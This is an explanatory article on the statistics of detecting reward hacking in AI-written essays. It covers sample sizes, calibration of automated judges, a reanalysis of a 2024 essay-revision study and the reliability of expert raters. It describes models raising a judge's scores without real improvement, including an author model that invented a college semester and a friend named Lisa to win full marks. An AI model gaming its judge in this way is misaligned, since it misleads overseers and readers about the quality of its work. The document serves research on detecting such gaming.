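# How many expert ratings it takes to detect reward hacking in AI-written essays

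## The detection problem and the sample-size formula

Reward hacking occurs when optimisation raises a model's score without a matching improvement in the work being scored. Essay writing is prone to it because no program can check an essay the way it can check a sum. Developers therefore rely on an automated judge, which is either a language model prompted with a scoring rubric or a reward model, a network trained to predict human judgements. The judge scores every essay, and optimisation pushes the writing model towards higher scores. Human experts can tell whether the essays have improved, but they are slow and expensive, so they read only a sample.

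In a hypothetical training run, the judge's mean essay score rises by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. Experts rate some essays from the start of the run and some from the end, and their mean rating rises by 0.4. The gap could mean that the model is exploiting the judge, or it could have other causes. A different small sample of essays might have given an expert rise of 1.0, or none at all, and one point from the judge may not represent the same difference in quality as one point from an expert. How many expert ratings would justify calling this exploitation?

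Human quality is the average score that an essay would get from a very large pool of qualified experts. Studies can only estimate it from a few ratings. A checkpoint is a saved state of the model or, when a model rewrites its essays under feedback without any training, a numbered round of revision. The gap at a checkpoint is the increase in the judge's score since the start of optimisation, converted to the experts' scale, minus the increase in human quality over the same period.

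### Three claims that ratings can test

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true objective. They called a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true value, and showed that this is a very strong condition that useful proxies will rarely meet. A developer therefore can't expect to pick a judge that is safe by construction. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language-model evaluation, emphasises the cause, which is that the model gains by exploiting omissions or artifacts in the measure. Neither definition specifies when an essay-writing run counts as hacked, and researchers have used different criteria.

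*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studies essays and treats a significant divergence between the judge's scores and the human scores as reward hacking. The matching test, called the gap test here, checks whether the judge's scores minus the human scores is above zero. A run can count as reward hacking under this test even if its essays improve, provided they improve more slowly than the judge's scores imply.

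Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter definition. They model the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and call it hacking when bias is rising while true quality is flat or falling. Detecting this requires a plateau test, which checks whether human-rated quality has stopped rising. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the strictest definition, under which a model is hacking only if its true reward has dropped below that of the model it started from. This requires a decline test, which checks whether human-rated quality has fallen.

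The invented run appears to show a gap. It shows no decline, since the experts' mean went up. Two checkpoints aren't enough to tell whether it has reached a plateau, because human quality might have climbed steadily to +0.4 or peaked at +0.5 and started down. The turnover is the point after which human quality falls while the judge's score still rises. The tests also need different data. Given that the judge's score is rising, the plateau and decline tests concern human quality alone, and only the gap test subtracts one scale from another.

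The judge's own score can rule out a decline in true quality without expert ratings, but only while the optimised model stays close to the starting model. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true gain, which depends on how far the optimised model has moved and on the correlation between judge score and true quality in the starting model's outputs. With a correlation of 0.5 and a judge gain of one standard deviation, the bound stays above zero only while the chi-squared divergence between the two models' outputs is below 1.33. The divergence must exceed that limit once the KL distance, the more usual measure of how far a model's outputs have moved, passes 0.85 nats. That is a short distance for reinforcement learning, so experts still have to rate the essays.

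### Putting the judge on the experts' scale

The judge's 1.5 points and the experts' 0.4 are not yet in the same unit. The place to find the exchange rate is the starting model's essays, before optimisation has had any chance to work on the judge. The simplest conversion matches means and standard deviations:

converted score = expert mean + (expert SD / judge SD) × (judge score − judge mean)

If expert ratings of the starting essays have an SD of 1.0 and the judge's scores have an SD of 1.5, the judge's gain of 1.5 points becomes 1.0 on the experts' scale. The gap is then 0.6 instead of 1.1.

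*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová et al., 2026) recommends this method for judges of spoken conversation, with a fixed set of 32 human-scored conversations as the anchor. With 32 conversations picked at random, matching cut the average distance between the judges' score distributions and the human one from 0.70 to 0.51. The method needs few human scores and makes scores from different judges comparable. It doesn't make a judge more accurate, because a straight-line conversion leaves the ranking of the conversations unchanged, and the best judge in the paper had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the human scores.

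This matters for detecting exploitation because a weakly correlated judge produces a gap between judge and human gains even if no model learns to exploit it. Suppose optimisation only makes the model favour essays that the judge scores highly, from among those the starting model could already have written. Some of those essays are good, and others are merely overrated by the judge. If judge and human scores have a correlation of 0.5 and a roughly linear relation, a gain of one SD in judge score comes with a gain of half an SD in human score. After SD matching, this leaves a gap of half an SD.

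Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, avoid this by fitting a curve that predicts the human label from the judge's score on the starting model's outputs. For each new model they then collect a few labels and test whether the mean residual (label minus prediction) is zero. The gap is the negative of that mean residual. In their benchmark of five models, the prediction held for a near-copy of the starting model, a stronger model and one with a different prompt. It failed for a deliberately unhelpful model, where the mean residual was −0.31. Their labels came from GPT-5, not from people, and the unhelpful model was never optimised against the judge, so the result shows only that the test catches a gross failure, and slow drift over a training run is harder to detect.

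In the invented run, where the correlation is 0.5, the regression line has a slope of one third. It converts the judge's 1.5 points to 0.5, which shrinks the gap to 0.1. Any judge of that accuracy would have produced most of what looked like exploitation.

The regression errs in the other direction when essays really improve. If training made every essay one expert point better and raised the judge's scores by 1.5 points, the regression would predict an expert gain of only 0.5, giving a gap of −0.5. That negative gap could mask exploitation happening at the same time. The two conversions therefore give a gap of zero under different conditions. Regression seems the better default for claiming exploitation, because it compares the result with what ordinary selection would produce, but a developer should choose a conversion before the run and report it with the gap.

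A gap that remains after the regression doesn't establish its own cause. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) counts as proxy error both the requirements an evaluator leaves out and those it assesses wrongly. Optimisation can turn an error that was rare in the starting model's work into a common one. If a judge gives too much credit for clean grammar, a gap will appear when the model's grammar improves, and many people would hesitate to call that hacking. Ratings establish the divergence, but someone then has to look at what changed in the essays. Wang and colleagues check for both when they date the onset of hacking. They train against a judge to which they have added a known bias, such as a bonus for self-praise. They date the onset to the first step at which the gap between the biased and clean scores has passed a threshold and the shortcut has become common among the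 high-scoring outputs.

### A model of one rating

To work out how many essays the experts must read, one needs a description of why their ratings vary:

rating = checkpoint mean + essay effect + rater severity + leftover noise

The checkpoint mean, the quantity of interest, is the average human-judged quality of essays from that checkpoint. The essay effect is how much better or worse an essay is than that average. Rater severity is a rater's tendency to score all essays high or low. Leftover noise is everything else that affects a rating, such as the rater's mood, fatigue, or dislike of essays about sport.

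The rating SD is the standard deviation of single expert ratings across essays. It is the natural unit for gaps because a half-point gap is more significant when all ratings fall between 6 and 8 than when they spread over six points. Reliability is the share of the variance in single ratings that comes from real differences between essays. At a reliability of 0.5, half of the variance comes from those differences and half comes from the raters. The 0.5 here is only illustrative, but double-scored writing exams provide real values.

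A good design can remove the severity term. If every rater reads equal numbers of essays from both checkpoints, in shuffled order and without knowing which is which, a harsh rater lowers both means equally and the difference between them does not change. Using separate panels can ruin the study. Suppose severity has an SD of 0.3, and five experts rate the early essays while five others rate the late ones. The difference between the panels' average severities then has an SD of about 0.19, nearly as large as a gap of 0.2, and adding more essays will not reduce it.

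*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) uses a richer model for human ratings of machine-written text, in which raters differ both in severity and in how strongly they respond to the change from one system to the other. The second difference is plausible for essays, where some experts will fall for a polished, empty style and others will not. Balancing does not cancel it, and only more raters average it out. The simpler model above treats it as part of the noise, so the sample sizes below are somewhat too small for a study with very few experts.

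### The formula

A test can come out significant when the true gap is zero. The probability of this error is the false alarm rate, which researchers usually set at 5%. A test can also miss a real gap. Power is the probability that the test detects a real gap of a given size, and the usual target is 80%.

Suppose experts rate *n* essays from the starting checkpoint and *n* from a later one, with *m* raters per essay, and that severity cancels. The mean at one checkpoint has a variance of (essay variance + noise variance / *m*) / *n*. The difference between two independent means has twice that. So the variance of the estimated human gain is *V* / *n*, where

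V = 2 × (essay variance + noise variance / m)

The judge costs little to run and can score thousands of essays, so for now we treat its converted gain as exact. The estimated gap then has a standard error of √(*V*/*n*).

With a 5% two-sided false alarm rate, the test comes out significant when the estimate is more than 1.960 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is *g*, estimates scatter around *g* in a bell curve, and 80% of them lie above *g* minus 0.842 standard errors. (Both constants are standard; *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculation, tabulates them.) For 80% power, those two points have to meet. That requires *g* to equal 1.960 + 0.842 = 2.802 standard errors. Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives

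n = 7.85 × V / gap²

Solving the formula for the gap shows that the smallest gap a design can detect with 80% power, called the minimum detectable gap, is 2.80 × √(*V*/*n*). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same expression for comparing two language models on a set of questions, where repeated answers to a question correspond to repeated ratings of an essay.

The constant 7.85 assumes a two-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. *The experimental design of postmortem studies*, a paper on statistical power in brain research, lists 10.51 for 90% power and 11.68 for a 1% false alarm rate at 80% power. A one-sided 5% test would lower the constant to 6.18. That choice is defensible because only a positive gap suggests hacking, but a two-sided test also detects runs in which the experts see more improvement than the judge does.

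In the first worked example, the rating SD is 1, the reliability is 0.5, and one expert reads each essay. Essay variance and noise variance are then both 0.5, so *V* = 2 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 2. Detecting a gap of 0.2 takes 7.85 × 2 / 0.04 = 392.5, which rounds up to 393 essays per checkpoint. Detecting a gap of 0.5 takes 63 essays per checkpoint.

| Gap, in rating SDs | Essays per checkpoint, 80% power | Essays per checkpoint, 90% power |
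| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,102 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 526 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 234 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 85 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of essays needed. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, a methodology guide, gives the same 393 and 63 for comparing two groups of students, and notes that the exact figure is 64, not 63. *Mind the Style* (2026), an experiment on how a chatbot's manner affects its users, calculated that detecting an effect of 0.3 would take 170 to 180 people per condition. It ended up with slightly fewer, 470 people across three conditions, or about 157 per condition.

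With one rater per essay, reliability does not affect the required sample size, because the essay variance and the noise variance always add up to 1. Reliability matters once a second expert rates the same essay, because the extra rating reduces the noise variance but not the essay variance. For the same reason, 100 essays with three ratings each provide less information than 300 essays with one rating each. At a reliability of 0.5, an analyst who treats the 300 ratings as independent gets a standard error that is too small by a factor of 1.4 and a false alarm rate well above the intended 5%. Simulation can test whether the money for a second rater would be better spent on another essay.

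The run with 1.5 points from the judge and 0.4 from the experts has an unconverted gap of 1.1, which takes 13 essays per checkpoint to detect. After SD matching the gap is 0.6, which takes 44 essays, and after regression it is 0.1, which takes 1,570. The choice of conversion changes the number of essays needed by a factor of more than a hundred, far more than any choice about power or false alarms. Realistic gap sizes have to come from actual optimisation curves.

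Using the same prompts at both checkpoints reduces the number of essays needed. Some of the essay variance is then shared, because a dull prompt produces dull essays at both checkpoints, and Miller's formula subtracts the shared part. With a correlation of 0.5 between the quality of paired essays, *V* falls from 2 to 1.5, and detecting a gap of 0.2 takes 295 essays per checkpoint instead of 393.

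The other adjustment is for error in the conversion, which is itself estimated from a limited number of ratings. Landesberg and Narayan found that this error accounted for more than half of the total uncertainty when only 5% of outputs carried labels. Its effect is smaller in the invented run. If the expert-rated essays from the starting checkpoint are also used to fit the regression line, the error in the slope raises the requirement by about 37%, from 393 essays to roughly 540.

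### When the difference is not significant

Suppose the developer can afford to have experts rate 63 essays per checkpoint, and the true gap is 0.2. The standard error is then 0.18 and the power is about 20%, so about four in five such studies will miss the gap. After a non-significant result, the developer could truthfully write "We found no significant evidence of reward hacking", but readers would learn almost nothing about the model from it.

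*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) makes this argument for studies in which people choose between two models' answers. Detecting a 56% win rate with 90% power takes about 731 judgements. Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous answers, typically has at most 500 per pair of models. Lee concludes that a failure to find a difference there reflects too few judgements rather than equally good models. Human evaluations of generated text have tended to be even smaller. Card and colleagues surveyed papers from a 2019 language-processing conference and found that 69% of the rating experiments used 100 items or fewer, most commonly with three ratings per item. Under the noisier of their two scenarios, that design has adequate power only for differences of about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 1.8 points on a scale from 1 to 10, more than the judge's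 whole gain in the invented run.

Underpowered studies also overstate the gaps they detect. With 63 essays per checkpoint, the estimated gap must exceed 0.35 to count as significant. If the true gap is 0.2, every study that detects it overstates it by at least three quarters. In a comparison of two classifiers with 25% power, Card and colleagues find that significant results exaggerate the true difference by a factor of 1.9 on average.

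The gap that goes into the formula should therefore be the smallest one that would change a decision, fixed before anyone rates an essay. Lee suggests estimating the effect from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements, but that estimate can be unreliable. In the worked example, a 56% win rate from 50 judgements has a standard error of 7 percentage points, which is larger than the 6-point advantage used to plan the study. Computing power afterwards from the observed gap doesn't help, because, as Card and colleagues point out, it only restates the p-value. Adding essays until the test turns significant will eventually produce a significant result even if there is no real gap. Testing many checkpoints causes a milder form of this problem, since ten tests at 5% each can raise the chance of at least one false alarm to as high as 40%.

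A developer who wants to say that a run is clean has to use a tolerance test. Whereas the usual test assumes that the gap is zero, a tolerance test assumes that it is at least as large as some stated tolerance, say 0.2. The developer needs enough data to reject this assumption, which in practice means computing a 95% confidence interval for the gap and checking that its upper end is below 0.2.

Two hypothetical studies both estimate the gap at 0.05. With 63 essays per checkpoint, the interval runs from −0.30 to 0.40, and with 393 it runs from −0.09 to 0.19. The larger study has ruled out a gap of 0.2, while the smaller one hasn't ruled out a gap close to 0.4. A summary that listed only p-values would omit this difference, because neither result is significant.

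The sample-size formula still applies, but the distance between the tolerance and the true gap replaces the gap. If the true gap is zero, 393 essays per checkpoint give an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below a tolerance of 0.2. If the true gap is 0.1, which is harmless by the developer's standard, the distance is 0.1 and the same chance requires 1,570 essays per checkpoint.

The plateau test is a tolerance test because it has to show that human quality has stopped rising, and failing to find a rise between two late checkpoints doesn't show that. The developer has to name the smallest further rise that would still count as progress and show that the true rise is below it. If that limit is 0.1 and human quality is exactly flat, this again takes 1,570 essays at each of the two checkpoints, even though a plot of thirty ratings per checkpoint will often seem to show a plateau.

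## Three raters per essay: the 2024 essay-editing study

The closest real case to the invented run is an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who had a language model rewrite college-application essays to satisfy a judge and paid people to rate every version. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 2023 models that OpenAI has since replaced several times, so the models' behaviour is now mostly of historical interest. The design still matters because few researchers have collected human ratings at every round of an essay-editing run, and we can calculate what this experiment could have detected.

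### How the essays were revised and rated

The experiment involved no training. One copy of a model played the author and another copy played the judge. The judge scored the essay and wrote feedback, the author rewrote the essay in response, and the judge assessed the new version. Five rounds produced six versions of each essay, including the original.

The starting essays were personal statements from a public collection that dates from 2019, too early for a chatbot to have written them. After filtering, 23 remained. Pan and colleagues suspected that hacking would depend on how much conversation history the author and the judge shared, so they included either one or three past rounds in each prompt. This made four settings, two in which the author and the judge had the same history and two in which one had more than the other. With 23 essays in four settings, each model produced 92 trajectories.

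The human raters were 23 freelancers from the hiring site Upwork, who earned $25 an hour. All were native English speakers with a background in the humanities, and each first did a trial round on essays of known quality, such as a professional essayist's and a middle-schooler's. They scored style, depth, detail and conventions (grammar and punctuation) from 1 to 10, then gave an overall score on the same scale. The models' prompts contained the same rubric. The researchers shuffled all the essays and assigned three random raters to each, never giving one rater two essays from the same trajectory.

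The two models produced 920 rewritten essays. With three raters per essay, these and the 23 originals required at least 2,829 ratings, or about 120 per rater. At ten minutes an essay, the wages would come to nearly $12,000.

Much of this is good practice. Raters didn't know which round an essay came from, and if they had, they might have expected a round-five essay to be better than the original. Random assignment also removed most of the distortion from harsh and lenient raters. Each round of one setting received 69 ratings, about three from each person, so no round depended on an unusually harsh panel.

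Even with the rule about trajectories, the average rater read about five versions of each original essay. Each original was the starting point for eight trajectories, four per model, so there were 41 versions of it to rate. Raters may judge an essay more harshly after reading several versions of it. Shuffling should spread that effect evenly over the rounds, so it probably adds noise rather than bias.

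### What the raters and the judge made of them

For GPT-3.5, the judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. The judge then scored the rewritten versions much higher than the humans did. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high.

The gap was obvious when author and judge had the same history, and larger when they shared three rounds than when they shared one. Pan and colleagues call the gap statistically insignificant when the histories were unequal. The problem was milder with GPT-4. Human scores for its essays lagged behind the judge's in the middle rounds, then rose towards the end.

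Among the individual rubric items, the GPT-3.5 judge's scores clearly agreed with the human scores only on conventions, where both kept rising. On style, depth and detail, the human scores stopped improving after the first rewrite or got worse in the last few rounds. This seems plausible, since punctuation is less open to disagreement than a writer's voice.

By the previous section's criteria, the GPT-3.5 runs show a gap where the histories were equal, and they suggest a turnover. The strictest definition of hacking would require the final essays to be worse than the originals, which the text doesn't claim.

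The most informative part of the experiment may be a second judge, which was the same model with the same rubric but no conversation history. It read one version at a time, as the humans did, and for GPT-3.5 its scores stayed close to theirs. This fits poorly with the explanation Pan and colleagues prefer, that author and judge share a single model's blind spots and drift towards essays that both misjudge. The second judge was also the same model, yet it didn't overrate those essays. The conversation history seems to have raised the first judge's scores. Perhaps a judge whose prompt contains its own request for deeper reflection gives credit for any new paragraph of reflection. If so, a developer could remove much of the gap between judge and human scores, without any human ratings, by having a judge with no conversation history score each checkpoint. The experiment can't settle which explanation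 is right, because it never used different models as author and judge.

One of the original essays printed in the paper begins "Everyone longs to be happy." By GPT-4's fifth rewrite, that sentence has become "In the grand waltz of life, we find ourselves in an incessant pursuit". The judge repeatedly asked for personal anecdotes, so the author model invented a difficult semester at college and then a cheerful lawyer friend called Lisa. Once the essay included Lisa, the judge gave it ten out of ten on every item. A human rater who saw only that version could not have known that Lisa was made up.

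If many of GPT-4's essays got full marks from the judge this early, some of the later agreement between the judge and the humans could be a ceiling effect, in which the human scores caught up because the judge's scores could not rise any further. One example is not enough to tell how common this was.

The GPT-3.5 example happens to test the judge's consistency, because its third rewrite is identical to its second, even though the prompt told the author not to just copy the essay. The judge still lowered its mark for detail from 9 to 7 and its mark for depth from 9 to 8. The printed judge scores also include a mark for originality, which is missing from the printed rubric. This mark may be left over from an earlier version. If it isn't, the judge and the humans were scoring slightly different things.

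### The smallest change that 23 essays can reveal

Calculating the study's power requires the standard deviation and reliability of the ratings. Pan and colleagues give neither in their text, and they don't say which test they used to call a result "insignificant". With three ratings on each of more than 900 essays, they had enough data to estimate reliability to within a few hundredths.

We therefore have to assume values, here a rating SD of 1.5 points on the ten-point scale and a reliability of 0.5. The total variance of 2.25 then splits into 1.125 from differences between essays and 1.125 from rating noise. Averaging three ratings cuts the noise variance to 0.375, so *V* in the sample-size formula is 2 × (1.125 + 0.375) = 3. For 23 essays at each of two rounds, the standard error of the change is √(3/23) = 0.36, and the minimum detectable change is 2.80 times that, or 1.0 point. That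 is a big change on this rubric, where the whole band for good but unexceptional work runs from 7 to 8.

This treats the essays in the two rounds as unrelated. That is too pessimistic, because they are versions of the same 23 originals, and a good original probably stays fairly good after rewriting. The table gives the minimum detectable change in points for one setting, at a reliability of 0.5.

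| Rating SD | Quality of the two versions unrelated | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 2.0 | 1.35 | 1.07 | 0.85 |

The correlation is hard to guess. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that when newer models revised student essays, they shifted the meaning much further than the students' own revisions did, and mostly in one direction. This happened even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections. If rewriting makes essays alike, their original differences in quality may disappear in the first round, although two late rounds could still closely resemble each other.

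Reliability has little effect on the minimum detectable change, which is 1.01 in the table. It would be 0.91 with a reliability of 0.3 and 1.11 with a reliability of 0.7. Higher reliability makes it larger because, with the rating SD held fixed, more of the variance is between essays, and extra raters can't average that out. Even an unlimited number of raters per essay would only reduce the minimum detectable change to 0.88.

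A reliability of 0.5 is plausible for this kind of writing. In *Distinguishing Between AI-Generated and Human-Written Electronic Residency Application Service (ERAS) Personal Statements*, four ear, nose and throat doctors and four lawyers rated ten statements written by applicants for medical training or by AI. Their intraclass correlation, a common measure of reliability, was 0.66. If that figure is for one reviewer's rating, 0.5 is a little low, but if it is for the average of all eight, a single rating has a reliability of about 0.2. Either way, the minimum detectable change in the essay-editing study is between about 0.85 and 1.1 points.

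Pooling the four settings gives 92 trajectories instead of 23, and the same formula then gives 0.5 points. This overstates the benefit of pooling, because all 92 trajectories start from the same 23 essays, so pooling doesn't make the starting score more precise. If three people rated each original once, the minimum detectable change from the start to the last round is about 0.8 points, or 0.6 with a correlation of 0.5 between versions. Pooling also helps less if some stories rewrite badly in every setting, because four trajectories from one story then provide less information than four from different stories.

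The study's evidence for a turnover is the fall in GPT-3.5's human scores between the last two rounds. Essays from neighbouring rounds are often nearly identical, so a correlation of 0.8 between their scores seems reasonable. At that correlation, the fall would have to be about 0.6 points to be detectable in one setting, and at least 0.3 points with all four settings pooled. Pan and colleagues give no figure or test for the fall in their text, so the evidence for a turnover is suggestive at best.

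These figures cover only the human scores. The judge scored each version once, and its scores for the duplicated essay show that they were noisy too. A full calculation for the gap would add this noise and subtract any variation the judge and the humans shared, since they scored the same essays. It's impossible to tell which correction is larger without the individual scores.

### Whether hacking was absent

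The paper is weakest in its treatment of the settings where author and judge had unequal histories. Pan and colleagues call the gap there insignificant, then write that reward hacking "does not occur". In their introduction, they more carefully describe it as diminished.

With a standard error of 0.36, any estimated gap below 0.71 points is insignificant. If the estimate in one of these settings were zero, the 95% interval would extend to a gap of 0.71, and if it were 0.6, the interval would extend to 1.3. An insignificant result alone therefore rules out only gaps of more than about 1.4 points. The study would miss a true gap of half a point about seven times in ten, or about six times in ten if the ratings of the two versions have a correlation of 0.5.

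A developer might well care about a smaller gap. Under the first set of assumptions, detecting a half-point gap in a single setting would take 95 original essays. If the true gap is zero, showing that it is below 0.3 would take 262.

The claim that sharing a history causes the hacking has a related problem. A gap of 0.8 points in one setting would be significant and a gap of 0.6 in another would not, even though the two gaps are nearly the same. The right test compares the settings directly, but the text doesn't report one. Because all four settings start from the same originals, the starting scores cancel, and the researchers could have compared 46 final essays from the equal settings with 46 from the unequal ones. That comparison could detect a difference of about 0.7 points.

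The claim could still be true. Both equal settings diverged and neither unequal one clearly did, as one would expect if a shared history matters. That isn't strong evidence by itself, because if two of the four settings diverged at random, they would be the two equal ones one time in six. The same caution applies to the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Pan and colleagues present only as a possible sign that stronger models are less susceptible.

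None of this undermines the main positive finding, because low power makes a gap easy to miss but doesn't produce one. If the divergence in the equal settings was significant, it was probably large, though a study of this size will tend to overestimate its size.

### Readers who suspect a machine

The human scores might also lag because raters mark down prose that sounds like AI, which would have little to do with the judge. People wrote the originals, and a model wrote every later version.

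For *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) had five admissions officers at an American public policy programme each rate up to 100 real application essays, half of them probably AI-written. The officers rated each essay's quality and how likely it was to be AI-written, both on six-point scales. Each step towards "very likely AI" was associated with a quality rating about 0.12 points lower, or 0.6 points across the full scale, even after adjusting for an automated measure of the essay's quality and for whether a detector had flagged it.

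The penalty may have been unusually strong because the programme had banned applicants from using AI. If the Upwork raters applied a milder penalty, it would have lowered their scores for every rewritten essay, and perhaps more in later rounds as the prose grew more florid. That would still count as a loss of human-rated quality, but it would be odd to describe it as the model exploiting the judge. Asking raters how likely they think it is that AI wrote each essay would at least show whether suspicion rises over the rounds.

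### Later revision studies

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models and human ratings at every round. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close in some respects.

The closest study, *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026), had GPT-5.6 draft patent applications and revise them over four rounds with a judge's feedback. In the faster of two reasoning modes, the judge's mean score rose from 5.43 to 6.71. The study also included a control that the essay study lacked, in which the model revised its drafts without seeing the judge's report. Those drafts reached 6.33, so about 70% of the gain appeared without the judge's feedback. A gap measured only in the first group would therefore mix the effect of the feedback with the effect of rewriting.

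A patent attorney scored 22 of the drafts. The judge's overall scores averaged 1.85 points higher than the attorney's, and the two correlated at 0.72. As with the essays, agreement varied by criterion, with a correlation of 0.83 for the quality of the figures but only 0.04 for how well the application would stand up to examination. Koike-Akino and colleagues warn that an improvement in the judge's scores doesn't establish that a professional would see one, and their sample was too small to settle this. Even if half of the 22 drafts had been first versions and half final ones, a single rater's scores could have revealed only a difference of about 1.2 rating SDs or more.

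*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used a different kind of human judgement to check AI reviewers' score gains. A model revised research papers in response to AI reviews, and the AI reviewers' average score for 22 AI-written papers rose from 5.79 to 6.09 after one revision. Human annotators found improvement on 81 of the 174 criticisms that rewriting could have addressed. So some of the gain was real, but this count doesn't show how much of the 0.30-point rise was. In a separate test, a model polished the wording of human-written papers while keeping their content, and the AI reviewers' scores rose from 5.69 to 5.94, nearly as much as after a full revision.

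Human preferences between pairs of texts have the same limitation. They show which text is better, but not whether it improved by as much as the judge's score implies, which is what the gap test checks. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained a reward model on professional writers' edits and used it to pick the best of several revisions. Nine experienced writers agreed with its preferences 66% of the time, and 72% when its scores differed by more than a point. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), which concerns replies to political propaganda, evaluators compared 480 pairs and consistently preferred the refined text when the judge's scores were far apart. These results are encouraging, and they count against the idea that optimising for a judge always ends badly.

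The remaining studies lack human ratings across successive rounds, where they would be most useful. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) follows scientific abstracts through ten rounds of revision by GPT-5.5, but checks their quality with another language model. *LLM Review* (2026) reports moderate agreement between human and AI scores for creative writing, but its round-by-round curves use only the AI scores.

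*iRULER* (2026), an experiment on feedback for people revising their own essays, includes the reliability check that the 2024 study left out. Two English tutors rated 96 essays, 24 of which they both read. They didn't know which kind of feedback each writer had received. Twenty-four shared essays give only a rough estimate of how well the tutors agreed. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.75.

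A better replication could reuse the 86 student essays from Abdulhai and colleagues, which date from 2021, before ChatGPT. Under the first set of assumptions, rating all 86 with three raters per essay would reduce the minimum detectable change in a single setting from 1.0 point to about 0.5.

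## How noisy expert essay scores are: a writing exam scored twice

The calculations for the essay-editing study relied on a guess that half the variance in single ratings comes from real differences between essays. Checking that guess requires essays that at least two people have scored independently, and writing exams are a good source of these. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) used tasks from the AP Chinese exam, which American high-school students take for college credit.

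The 30 writers were college students in their third or fourth year of Mandarin. Each wrote two stories based on a series of pictures and two replies to an email, with 15 minutes for each text. Two experienced exam raters and seven language models scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6.

### Splitting a score into its sources

Generalizability theory is a method for working out how much of the variation in scores comes from each feature of the testing situation, which here are the writer, the task and the rater. It also separates the interactions between these features, whereas older measures of reliability lump all error together.

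In one of the story tasks, a woman leaves her phone in an airport restaurant and an employee returns it. Suppose a student's story gets a 5. The student may write well in general, the task may be easy, or the rater may be generous. The student may also happen to know the vocabulary for airports, which is an interaction between person and task. The rater may like this student's style in every text (person and rater), or be generous about this story but not the other one (task and rater). Everything else goes into a residual:

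score = overall mean + person + task + rater + person × task + person × rater + task × rater + residual

Because every student did every task and both raters read everything, Song and colleagues could estimate a variance for each term. If one rater's scores are higher by the same amount on every text, for example, the difference belongs to the rater term. If they are higher only for certain students, it belongs to person × rater. These are the estimates for the human raters, in squared points:

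| Source | Stories | Emails | What it reflects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 0.286 | 0.504 | Some students write better on every task |
| Task | 0.090 | 0.103 | Some tasks are easier for everyone |
| Rater | 0.091 | 0.096 | One rater is harsher throughout |
| Person × task | 0.093 | 0.297 | Different students do well on different tasks |
| Person × rater | 0.059 | 0.054 | The raters favour different students |
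| Task × rater | 0.000 | 0.004 | The raters are harsh on different tasks |
| Residual | 0.068 | 0.088 | Everything else |

Suppose one rater reads all 30 answers to a single story task. The task's difficulty and the rater's overall severity affect every score equally, so they don't change how the stories compare. Real differences between the stories come from the person and person × task terms, which add up to 0.379. The noise comes from the person × rater term and the residual, which add up to 0.127. The reliability of a single rating is 0.379 / (0.379 + 0.127) = 0.75. The same calculation for emails gives 0.85.

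An exam board uses a story about a lost phone to judge how well a student writes Chinese in general, so a student's luck with the topic counts as error. The person × task variance stays in the denominator but is no longer in the numerator, and reliability drops to 0.286 / 0.506 = 0.57. The board needs to set more tasks rather than hire more raters, because even an unlimited number of raters reading one story per student would raise reliability only to about 0.75.

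Detecting reward hacking means measuring the quality of the essays themselves, so the sample-size formula should use 0.75. The drop to 0.57 still matters for choosing prompts. A checkpoint, like a student, may do better on some prompts than on others. If all 393 essays from a checkpoint answered the same ten prompts, that unevenness would not average out over the essays. With a variance of 0.093, it would shift the difference between two checkpoints by about 0.14 points, or roughly 0.2 rating SDs on this exam. This is probably too pessimistic, because each student wrote each story only once, so the 0.093 includes the luck of a single attempt. Even so, using a different prompt for every essay takes little effort.

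The seven language models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to o1 and now long out of date, had a single-rater reliability of only 0.54 on the stories and a residual variance of 0.311, more than four times that of the humans. Most of this variance is probably disagreement between models, since a single model can score very consistently. When *iRULER* had GPT-4.1 score each of 640 essays five times, at a setting that minimises randomness, the total scores for an essay had an SD of just 1.7 points out of 100. Their agreement with expert scores was 0.68, where 1 would be perfect. A developer who keeps the same judge throughout a run can expect little random noise from it, but its scores may still be inaccurate.

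### Harsh and lenient raters

One of the two human raters gave higher overall scores than the other on all four tasks, by 0.31 to 0.55 points. For stories, the rater variance was 0.091, so the SD of rater severity was 0.30 points. A balanced design allows us to leave severity out, which gives a rating SD of √0.506, or 0.71 points.

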